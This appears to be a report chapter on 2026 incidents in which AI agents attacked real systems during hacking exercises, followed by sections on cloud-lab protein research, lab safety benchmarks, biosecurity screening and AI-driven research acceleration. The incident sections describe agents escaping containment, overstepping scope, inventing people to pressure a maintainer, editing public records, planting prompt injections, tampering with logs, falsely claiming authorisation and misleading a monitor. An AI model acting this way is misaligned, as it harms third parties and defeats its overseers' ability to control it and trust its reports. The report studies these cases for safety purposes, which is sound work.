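In its reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 described 72% of the results it received as part of the simulation, clearly identified about 1% as signs of the real internet, and did not address whether the other 27% were simulated or real. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same results one at a time, without the history, they judged 79% to be real. The model could recognise the evidence but rarely did so during the task.

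The researchers then strengthened the evidence that the internet was real, just before the point where the model committed to publishing the package. The share of re-runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of them. When a line stated outright that the machine was on the public internet, the model stopped uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of those re-runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

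Opus 4.7 responded instead to evidence that access was not permitted. In unedited re-runs, it acted against the real company's site 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed an established business only lowered this to 67%, since the model already treated the company as real. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and most of those cases involved only reading. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero. Asked whether it had authorisation, the model said yes in 75% of samples, but when researchers then asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that it had none.

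Reminders of scope also worked on Mythos 5, but their effect faded as the model took more turns. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the latest message, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns had followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which a model continues largely because it has already been doing so.

The research model's decision to stop, which had looked encouraging in July, was unusual. When researchers restarted the model from the moment it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs. When they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real, it always backed off. The model may also have continued partly because it had no way to end the task. In another set of re-runs, researchers told it that it could end an impossible task without penalty, and it always did so within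 four turns of losing its target.

A model can act responsibly without knowing for certain whether a system is real. Researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. Even a 1% chance is high when the possible harm is malicious software on strangers' computers and the benefit is one solved exercise.

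None of this establishes what the models believed, if "belief" is the right word. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when researchers described the question as private, so its answers depended partly on who seemed likely to read them. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In 19% of the steps where Mythos 5 described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, the translation suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence because the translations can contain fabricated details. The re-runs depend less on what a model says about itself, but they are also flawed because the model starts with a history of its own dubious actions and, in the longer re-runs, another copy of Claude simulates the internet.

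### Newer models in a replica

Anthropic also built new exercises and tested eight models on them. In one, a model could obtain the flag only by going outside the stated scope, onto a simulated internet. An action counted as severely harmful if it involved faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. A second set of tasks covered ordinary software and data work that a model could not finish without testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox.

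| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Severe action in the hacking exercise fell from about 80% in Mythos 5 to about 30% in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. However, several older models were already at or below 30%, so the drop looks more like recovery from one unusually bad model than steady progress. A rate of 30% is also not reassuring, because Opus 4.7 scored 22% in this exercise and had attacked a real company in four runs. The sandbox results, by contrast, show fairly consistent improvement. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the worst of its models on the sandbox tasks too, although its own figures are higher for Sonnet 4.6.

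The percentages are rough. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised them, and nobody knows how often models are given impossible tasks in real work. A more serious limitation is that the replica was a simulation, and in every harmful run the model had correctly stated that at least part of the situation was fake. The exercise therefore can't show what the same model would do if it made that judgement about a real system.

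A model that recognises a test might treat harmful actions as harmless, or it might behave well because it is being graded. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

### Two incidents without the false statement

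In late July 2026, AI models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The exercise comprised 122 runs across seven models, and AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The Mythos 5 actions came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

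In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity so that it looked harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. In other cases, agents tried to plant prompt injections for other AI systems to pick up. One also left public messages offering to collaborate with agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

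AISI noticed the activity on 28 July because its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. It shut down the runs within an hour and found no resulting harm to anyone. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

Nobody had wrongly told these agents that they had no internet access, so this sort of behaviour can occur without such a false statement. The set-up had other faults. AISI had not forbidden the agents to deceive people, and in some runs a badly written prompt implied that no legitimate solution existed. But agents behaved this way even in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

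Agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment that was supposed to be sealed. They exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July. It then let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work on its premises for a total of six days. The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a hack lasting several days that agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

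About 1,200 agents used the board, each in its own sandbox, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on all of ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the cheats, partly by trying to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that about 700 agents took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the scoring software worked, and that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Transcripts are the main evidence in all these investigations, so any falsification affects more than this case.

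At least one agent refused. On the forum LessWrong, a reader discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quoted the agent's reasoning, in which it called the activity malicious. Another reader objected to the restrictive terms on which OpenAI had granted access. The report states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

Anthropic's agents each worked alone, through a connection that someone had left open, and the company found no attempt to conceal what they did. OpenAI's agents broke out of their containment and worked together, and AISI's agents deceived people. All three groups of agents were pursuing their assigned tasks, and none of the investigations found an agent with an unrelated goal.

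### Containment or alignment

These incidents can be seen as containment failures. Anthropic believes that its own would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. The set-ups also made such incidents more likely because they gave the models false information, did not state the scope of the exercise and sometimes left no working way to give up. The filters on Anthropic's released products would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

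The open connection explains how the models reached real companies, but not why Opus 4.7 attacked one it had identified as real, or why stronger evidence barely changed what Mythos 5 did. The containment view fits OpenAI's case even less well, because the agents' own behaviour caused the containment to fail.

Training also made a difference. Anthropic had built deliberately impossible training tasks and rewarded the model for accepting that it could not complete them. It left these tasks out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now calls this a mistake. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. In a separate experiment, researchers trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. This variant attacked a simulated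 Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but these comparisons are good evidence that training affects how a model behaves when containment fails.

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents and have the motives behind the most serious ones investigated, ideally by outsiders. This recommendation implies that a sealed network is not a complete remedy.

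The evidence supports both diagnoses, but their relative importance depends on the setting. A hacking test can usually run without the internet, but an agent that books travel or manages a firm's email needs it, so that agent's safety depends on narrow permissions, monitoring and the model's own behaviour. The model's behaviour can also affect the monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

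Since August, Anthropic has asked outside testers to check that every exercise is solvable, to use a monitor that can end a run, and to phrase limits as instructions. If someone leaves a connection open, "You do not have internet access" becomes false, but "You should not access the internet" still applies. The fading effect of the reminders suggests that even a clear instruction may lose force over a 30-hour run. However, Mythos 5 was already close to a harmful step when it received those reminders, and an instruction given at the start may hold better.

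## Running laboratory research

The agents in those incidents needed only a network connection to do harm. An agent that does laboratory research also needs machines, materials and, so far, people to load them. In 2025 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston, which supplied all three. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, a February 2026 preprint by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how the model spent six months searching for a cheaper way to make a protein. The two companies paid for the study, and all its authors work or used to work for one of them.

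The method, cell-free protein synthesis, makes protein without growing living cells. The laboratory adds DNA that encodes the protein, along with sugars, salts and other reagents, to the contents of broken-up bacteria, known as lysate. The companies chose a protein that glows green, so a machine can measure how much protein a mixture has produced by its brightness. GPT-5 had to find the mixture with the lowest cost per gram of protein. The search needed so many trials because the ingredients interact in ways that are hard to predict.

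### The six rounds

GPT-5 designed one plate at a time. A plate is a plastic tray, here with 384 wells that each hold 20 microlitres, less than half a drop. Each design specified 78 mixtures with four copies of each, and the remaining wells held reference samples and controls. A validation program rejected malformed designs. Other software turned accepted designs into instructions for Ginkgo's machines, and robotic arms and a transport track moved the plates between dispensers, incubators and readers. Most plates spent about 20 hours at 30°C. The yields then went back to GPT-5, which wrote a notebook entry interpreting them and designed the next plates. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that this analysis and redesign took about an hour per cycle.

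The study numbers its rounds from 0:

| Step | Plates | Mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no earlier results or examples |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from Step 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra reagents, chosen from GPT-5's suggestions |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, a computer, analysis software, a rival laboratory's paper, more data, better DNA and lysate |
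| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Same approach as Step 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A new method of scoring designs |

Each round produced a cheaper recipe than the one before. The cheapest cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the published record of $698 from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford, and it made 27% more protein per litre. The $422 figure comes from follow-up tests in 2-millilitre tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen than in the robots' small wells. The same recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre in the tubes but only 0.29 in the wells.

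The preprint's results section reports 480 plates and 29,527 distinct mixtures, but OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), reports 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures. The preprint's discussion also uses the larger totals for everything the team ran, and gives 480 as the number of plates GPT-5 designed in the six rounds. So the team seems to have run about 100 other plates. At the average of roughly 62 new mixtures per plate, these would account for most of the difference in mixtures, but neither document explains their purpose. The mixtures in the preprint's table also add up to 28,008 rather than 29,527. For the 3/n bound on accident rates, the 480 plates are a better count of independent trials than the 29,527 mixtures.

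### What people still did

Smith and colleagues say that human work in the laboratory was mostly limited to preparing, loading and unloading materials. But in their list of contributions, they also credit more than 40 people at Ginkgo with writing the robots' protocols, making the lysate and DNA, mixing the stock solutions, monitoring the equipment remotely and running the manual tests. In Step 0, GPT-5 noted in its notebook that copies of the same mixture gave widely different yields, but staff made the repairs. They diluted some stocks so that a machine could dispense them more accurately, and changed others to reduce precipitation.

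Ginkgo cofounder Reshma Shetty said that humans chose the problem and the experimental limits, while GPT-5 worked out the details of each design (Buntz, 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*).

Some of the savings came from those limits. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the Stanford recipe, which was 30% lysate by volume. Ginkgo's standard protocol used 25% lysate and less DNA, regardless of what GPT-5 added. GPT-5 found other ingredients that still gave a high yield. Before it had seen the Stanford paper, it also suggested replacing an expensive group of ingredients with cheaper ones, a change that was central to the Stanford recipe. Jewett nevertheless calls the final recipe "broadly similar" to his laboratory's.

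### How the model's permissions grew

GPT-5 began with a fixed list of reagents and no tools. In its notebook entries, it kept suggesting reagents that were not on the list, so the team asked it to rank its suggestions, bought those that were commercially available and added them for Steps 2 and 3. In Step 3, the team gave it internet access, a computer, data analysis packages and the Stanford paper. Since it now had a computer, they also gave it the validation program's code to help it use the additional data they were returning.

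Results improved sharply in Step 3, but the team had introduced better DNA and lysate at about the same time, and the experiment was not designed to show how much each change contributed. This makes it hard to take away permissions such as internet access, which may have added risk without improving the results.

Each addition was reasonable for this task, but together they would have made a safety assessment written at Step 0 inaccurate. That assessment would have covered a model that could not look anything up, run code or read the rules used to check its designs. Reading the rules helps a model avoid designs that would be rejected, but it could equally help a model find designs that satisfy the rules while defeating their purpose. Nothing in the study suggests that GPT-5 did this.

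A much smaller project at the University of Toronto had the same problem even though its designers had written limits into the software. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, gave an agent built on Claude Opus 5 control over which of 28 chemical samples an instrument would measure. A researcher approved a limit of 20 measurements, but about 20 minutes later decided that every sample should be measured and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved limit, so the change went directly into the campaign's records without going through the approval step. The agent used exactly 20 measurements, which was within the original limit.

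People gave the agent in Toronto and GPT-5 in Boston more authority to get better or fuller results; neither system had seized any. A limit on a system's authority therefore needs an easy, recorded way to change it, or researchers will change it some other way.

### What the validation program could check

Ginkgo's validation program was built with Pydantic, a common tool for checking that data have the right form. It checked each design at three levels:

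- **The plate:** the layout, the controls and the reserved columns.
- **The sample:** the required number of copies of each mixture.
- **The reagents:** whether each one was in stock and its volume was within the permitted range.

These checks rejected enough designs that the team had GPT-5 generate twice as many as needed. Of the 480 plates that passed and ran, two had fundamental flaws. Smith and colleagues conclude that hallucinations (confident errors by a language model) were rare. But the figure of two in 480 leaves out every design the program rejected, so it measures how well the model and the program worked together rather than how often the model was wrong.

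On one of the flawed plates, GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of a buffer solution to make room for other reagents, which took the total above 20 microlitres. The team then added a rule against this. Scientific American appears to describe the same plate, but in its version the model gave the water a negative volume, and technicians noticed the problem but ran the plate anyway with slightly more liquid than specified. The preprint, however, lists the flaw among those discovered afterwards. If the technicians did notice, they caught the error and chose to proceed despite it. The extra liquid was harmless here, but people whose job is to keep plates moving may come to treat an invalid design as something to work around.

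The other flaw was in converting nanolitres to microlitres. GPT-5 divided by a million instead of a thousand, so every well ended up with only glucose and ribose. The program accepted the plate because it was correctly formatted and broke no rules, even though such a mixture cannot make protein.

A validation program of this kind cannot determine why someone wants an experiment, or whether individually safe steps are dangerous together. Ginkgo's project was safe mainly because people had chosen a harmless protein and supplied its DNA, the reagents were ordinary, and GPT-5 could only vary the recipe. If someone had supplied DNA for a harmful protein, the experiments would still have passed the checks on volumes and copies.

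Other systems have a similar gap. In Toronto, software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 requests. One was an attempt to use the instrument before the researcher had enabled the agent; others would have measured a sample twice or overfilled the queue. The checks prevented waste and conflicts, but Liu and colleagues describe them as "operational rather than chemical". *PUDA* (2026) presents software that connects agents to laboratory equipment. An agent can choose from named commands but cannot rewrite the code that drives a machine. The software leaves device-specific hazards to that code, physical interlocks, laboratory procedures or human review.

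In August 2026 Anthropic began sharing its Model Hardware Standard, under which each device's driver (the software that controls it) comes with a file listing the safety limits the driver will enforce. An agent can then read a heater's maximum temperature before using it. The limit is valuable because it applies even if the agent is mistaken. But it doesn't account for what is being heated, so the driver could still let an agent heat a solvent past the temperature at which it catches fire.

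### Accidents

*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for chemistry, warns that a single wrong command about the order of reagents, the temperature or a hazardous material could cause a spill, a fire or an explosion. Many such accidents come from combining things that are safe separately. Two approved reagents can react violently with each other. A mixture that stays cool in a tiny well can overheat in a large flask, because the heat it produces grows with its volume while the heat it loses depends on its surface area. Two harmless procedures may also send incompatible waste to the same container, which is easy to overlook because the combined waste belongs to no single experiment.

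The Ginkgo project carried little risk from these hazards. Its reactions ran at a mild temperature, and even by the larger count, all the mixtures, in four copies each, add up to only about three litres over six months. Its record is therefore weak evidence about the safety of automated chemistry with flammable solvents or high pressures.

Several benchmarks test whether models recognise laboratory hazards. In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) photographed laboratory scenes with cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists, and built 164 tasks around them at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. The model should carry out harmless tasks, either check its work or stop and alert a person on tasks of intermediate risk, and refuse highly dangerous ones. Models first answer multiple-choice questions about each scene, then take an open-ended test in which they identify the hazards and write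 a plan.

| Result (%) | Human | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 92.0 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 73.2 |
| Open-ended safety score | 87.3 | 53.7 | 52.6 | 51.2 |
| Plans that passed | 85.4 | 50.0 | 42.1 | 41.5 |
| Danger underestimated in the riskier tasks | 5.5 | 32.9 | 22.9 | 26.5 |

The models did much worse when they had to identify hazards without a list of possible answers, as they would have to in a laboratory. They also seemed better at reasoning about hazards than at perceiving them. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 scored 91.5% for reasoning and 69.3% for perception. For example, a model may correctly identify two liquids as unsafe to mix but fail to detect the transparent beaker that contains one of them.

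These scores date from March 2026 and the models in the table from 2025, so today's leading models probably do better. The scores are more useful for identifying the weakness than for measuring its current size. GPT-5.2 also helped write the tasks, which may have affected its score. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that no model scored above 70% at identifying hazards, but it tested models of GPT-4o's generation, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

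Newer agents still have trouble recognizing when an error has a physical cause. When the biotechnology company Genentech tried the Model Hardware Standard on a routine protein test, some samples foamed and caused errors. Claude treated the errors as a software bug until researchers guided it to the physical cause. Anthropic says that its models' spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. Foam in a protein sample causes only a short delay, but an agent that responds to an unexpected pressure reading by debugging the sensor software could lose the time in which someone might have prevented an accident.

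### False findings

An autonomous laboratory can also cause harm by misinterpreting its results. In a closed loop, each result helps determine the next experiment, so an early mistake can send the search in the wrong direction. Other researchers and AI systems may then build on the published result. If a compound is wrongly reported as stable or non-toxic, someone may later handle it without protection.

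A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in Berkeley, California, became the best-known example. It mixes and heats powders to make inorganic materials, then identifies the products from the way they scatter X-rays. In November 2023 its developers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds of the 58 it attempted, in 17 days of independent operation. Chemistry World reports that Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon raised "very serious problems" with the analysis. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton then prepared a fuller critique, which found systematic errors in both the computational and the experimental work, according to the magazine's article *Are we rushing ahead with AI in the lab?*

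Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab group, replied with further evidence that the samples contained the right elements. This does not show that the samples were the claimed compounds, since the same elements can combine into different compounds, or into a known compound with its atoms less neatly arranged. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that Ceder also conceded that a human could refine the X-ray analysis better.

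In 2026 the developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, published *Author Correction*, which acknowledges the concerns about identification and novelty. After manual re-examination of the X-ray patterns and peer review, the correction upholds 36 of the 40 reported successes and treats four as inconclusive. It also explains that "novel" had meant new to the laboratory's prediction software, not necessarily new to science. The developers have replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in the original paper's title.

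The correction supports more of the chemistry than the early criticism might have suggested, although the re-analysis came from the team whose work was in dispute. The novelty claim has held up less well. A-Lab's software could establish only that a material was missing from its own records, but its developers presented this as a discovery. The experiments took 17 days, and it took more than two years for the published paper to reflect this difference.

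The Toronto study shows a better way to handle the same problem. Its agent noticed that two samples had probably failed to transfer and that a third measurement was of poor quality. It detected an impurity in the weakest samples, so it reported those yields as upper limits. Three chemists checked how it had identified the product. The team then made a pure sample of the expected compound by a published method and confirmed that it gave the same signals. This last test is especially convincing because it did not rely on the agent's interpretation. The ranking of the reactions is still somewhat uncertain, since the team ran each one only once.

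Ginkgo's result was easier to verify than A-Lab's because it is easy to see whether a protein glows. Picking the best of thousands of noisy measurements tends to select some that were high by chance, but the team retested the winners, which removes much of this effect. The comparison with Stanford is less reliable because it uses Stanford's published figures rather than a side-by-side test. One recipe reportedly made 188% more protein than Stanford's in the small wells, but its yield was 0.72 grams per litre with a standard deviation of 0.38. The results also may not carry over to other products. When the team used one of its best recipes to make twelve other proteins, only six were clearly visible in a standard laboratory test.

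### Whether remote laboratories replace skill

Dual-use research is research whose results could be used to do good or serious harm. Making proteins cheaply is a mild example, since it helps people develop medicines but also helps anyone else who wants a protein, whatever their purpose. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that using a model to improve laboratory protocols may have implications for biosecurity, and says it assesses these under its safety framework.

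Much of the concern about cloud laboratories is that they could remove the need for bench skills. Biological work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire at the bench and find hard to put into words. This has protected the public, because someone who has read how to make a dangerous organism usually still cannot make one. But a cloud laboratory's robots pipette equally well whatever the customer's own skill. If a language model can write the protocol and a remote laboratory can carry it out, a person with neither the knowledge nor the practical skill might obtain the result.

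RAND, an American research organisation, has counted 15 organisations with cloud laboratories. Sceptics reply that only a handful are open to customers, and that those question clients about their work. The sceptics' count is the better measure of present access, because it includes only laboratories that a stranger could use. But access is growing. On 2 March 2026 Ginkgo opened its Cloud Lab to outside researchers, with prices starting at $39 per run. Questioning clients works well when there are few of them and each project is large, but it will be harder to do properly if thousands of customers, or their agents, place small orders at that price.

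The Ginkgo study also suggests that less skill has disappeared than the argument implies. Experienced staff wrote the robots' protocols and prepared the lysate, DNA and stock solutions. When reagents precipitated, staff tested and changed the stocks. Much of the skill had moved from the customer to the laboratory's employees. A malicious customer would have to deceive those employees, which makes the laboratory a useful place to stop misuse.

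That protection would weaken if malicious people could assemble automated laboratories. Connecting instruments from different manufacturers normally takes specialists weeks or months, and Anthropic reports that its hardware standard cuts this to hours or minutes. Malicious users would still need the equipment, the materials and enough experience to notice when something had gone wrong. Anthropic has so far limited the standard to selected partners, but it plans to make it open source, and then it could not easily control who uses it. The company says it is developing further safeguards against physical misuse.

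### What AI adds for novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the most direct evidence, a randomised trial in which 153 novices did real laboratory work. Some could use language models and the rest had only the internet. The tasks together modelled a workflow from virus research. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core of the workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. Chance could easily explain the difference.

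The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. In the pooled estimate, the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range included no benefit. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models than against a modest one.

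By contrast, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without them on biology problems that needed only a computer. Together, the two studies suggest that the models helped novices much more with knowledge than with manual skill.

These results are reassuring about novices working alone at a bench, but less so about novices using cloud laboratories, which supply the manual skill that the models could not. Neither study gave participants an automated laboratory, so neither measured what novices could do with both a model and a remote laboratory. The models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. Repeating the bench trial with current models would be useful, but a trial in which novices direct a remote laboratory on a harmless task would address the main uncertainty more directly.

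### Screening customers, protocols and DNA

Laboratories and their suppliers can try to stop misuse at several points, including customer screening, in which staff check who is placing an order, their institution and whether the work has a plausible purpose. AI companies can also screen customers. Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)* describes an application for researchers in which a different Claude model may handle some sensitive life-science requests, while vetted research organisations can apply for wider access. Vetting deters strangers, but it does little to stop a trusted employee with bad intentions or a criminal who has stolen an employee's account.

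In protocol screening, staff or software examine the materials and steps of the proposed work and what they would produce. Ginkgo's validation program did not attempt this check. It is difficult because legitimate and harmful projects share most of their techniques, so a reviewer has to consider the purpose of the whole project. A customer who divides the work among several laboratories may show each of them only an innocent part. Laboratories could compare their records to detect this, but customers pay them to keep unpublished research confidential.

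In DNA-order screening, companies that manufacture genetic material use software to compare each ordered sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, so a specialist judges whether a close match is significant and may ask the customer to explain the order. The method's reliance on resemblance is a growing weakness, because AI protein-design tools can produce new sequences that do the same job as a known one without looking much like it. Screening requirements also differ between countries, and a careful company cannot stop a customer from ordering elsewhere.

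Agents complicate all of these checks. A laboratory may receive an order from a model acting for a company that is itself acting for a client. The model can give a plausible reason for the work, and it may also supply false identities, as Mythos 5 agents did when they invented people to pressure an open-source maintainer. A laboratory that takes orders from agents therefore needs to verify the person or organisation behind each order without relying on what the agent writes.

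## Running research on AI systems

An agent that experiments on AI systems writes code that trains or modifies a model, runs the code, reads the score and tries something else. It needs no reagents, robots or technicians. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 took six months to complete six rounds of experiments. By contrast, each trial in an Anthropic study described below needed about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a team of five agents could run roughly 150 trials in two days.

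A failed experiment on an AI system doesn't physically injure anyone, and researchers can delete a bad model, but some results stay in use. The experiment may produce a model for the public, a successor to the agent that ran it, or a test that developers will later use to judge that agent.

### What a mistake carries forward

The most contained case is tuning, in which an agent trains another model further to change its behaviour. Suppose an agent trains a small chatbot to stop flattering its users, and the training also makes the chatbot worse at following instructions. The fault affects that model and its copies. Developers who test for it can find it and go back to the earlier version.

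If an agent is training its own successor, a fault in its work can spread into later research. Suppose the agent selects training examples in which an AI reports success on tasks it failed. The successor may learn to misreport its own experiments in the same way, and may then choose the training examples for the next model. The people overseeing the research would be relying on those reports to find the fault.

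An agent can also change its behaviour without training anything, by editing its tools or memory. If it writes a note that a safety check is broken and can be skipped, every later session starts with that advice. The model is unchanged, so developers who re-test only the model will find nothing wrong.

A mistake in a safety test affects every model that developers judge with it. If an agent designs an honesty test that misses one kind of lie, models that tell that kind of lie will pass. Developers who use the scores to choose between training methods may favour a method that shifts a model's lies to the kind the test misses. The mistake is hard to spot because the models' scores look good.

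### One researcher directing agents

Mirendil, an American startup that aims to automate AI research, had a single researcher direct agents to train a coding model, Mirendil-Base. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026), the researcher decided what to try and which findings to believe. The agents ran the experiments, worked out why some had failed and, by Mirendil's count, wrote more than 99% of the code. The project took three and a half months, and its computing cost less than $10 million, including the agents' usage, data processing, preliminary experiments and the final training run.

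These are the company's figures. The cost excludes wages, and nobody can calculate how much time the agents saved without a comparable project done by people alone. The 99% figure covers only who wrote the code, and the person still made the most important decisions. In Mirendil's own test of five models, Mirendil-Base had the second-best average score at predicting code from seven outside repositories, but the test does not measure whether the model can write working software.

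Mirendil then trained the model further to make Fern, which is designed for coding and research and can power agents on the company's platform. This means that a model agents helped to build can now do research itself, and any flaw those agents introduced could still be present in Fern.

Discovery Loop, a company that the computer scientist Jeff Dean and three colleagues founded in August 2026, also uses agents to improve its own infrastructure. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) reports more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops" and says the company's productivity per person is at least ten times what its staff have seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics". He doesn't name the metrics. The number of loops also doesn't show how many of them improved anything or how many of the changes a person checked.

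### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most thorough outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup of 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them.

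The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

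AI's share of this acceleration is less certain. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. Its staff guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but they think other factors mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher they interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Slow progress at Anthropic before then could also make the change look larger than it was. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found an acceleration in data from 2023 onwards that seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A new kind of model can therefore speed up progress on such an index even if people do the research, so the index alone is not enough to determine the cause.

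METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement. METR took no payment, though it depends on companies for future access. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

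The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress caused by AI as a threshold. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The published measurement has a range of 1.1 to 2.9, so it doesn't show whether the true figure is above or below two.

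OpenAI's evidence comes from its own measurements. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published in September, reports that the company now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, adds the company's figure that agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. This ratio doesn't measure the value of the work, and the extra days may go into experiments that researchers would once have skipped as unpromising. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind such measures. A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), tracks agent use, researchers' time, code and experiments, as well as OpenAI's version of the capability index,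 which is the only one of these that measures how good the resulting models are.

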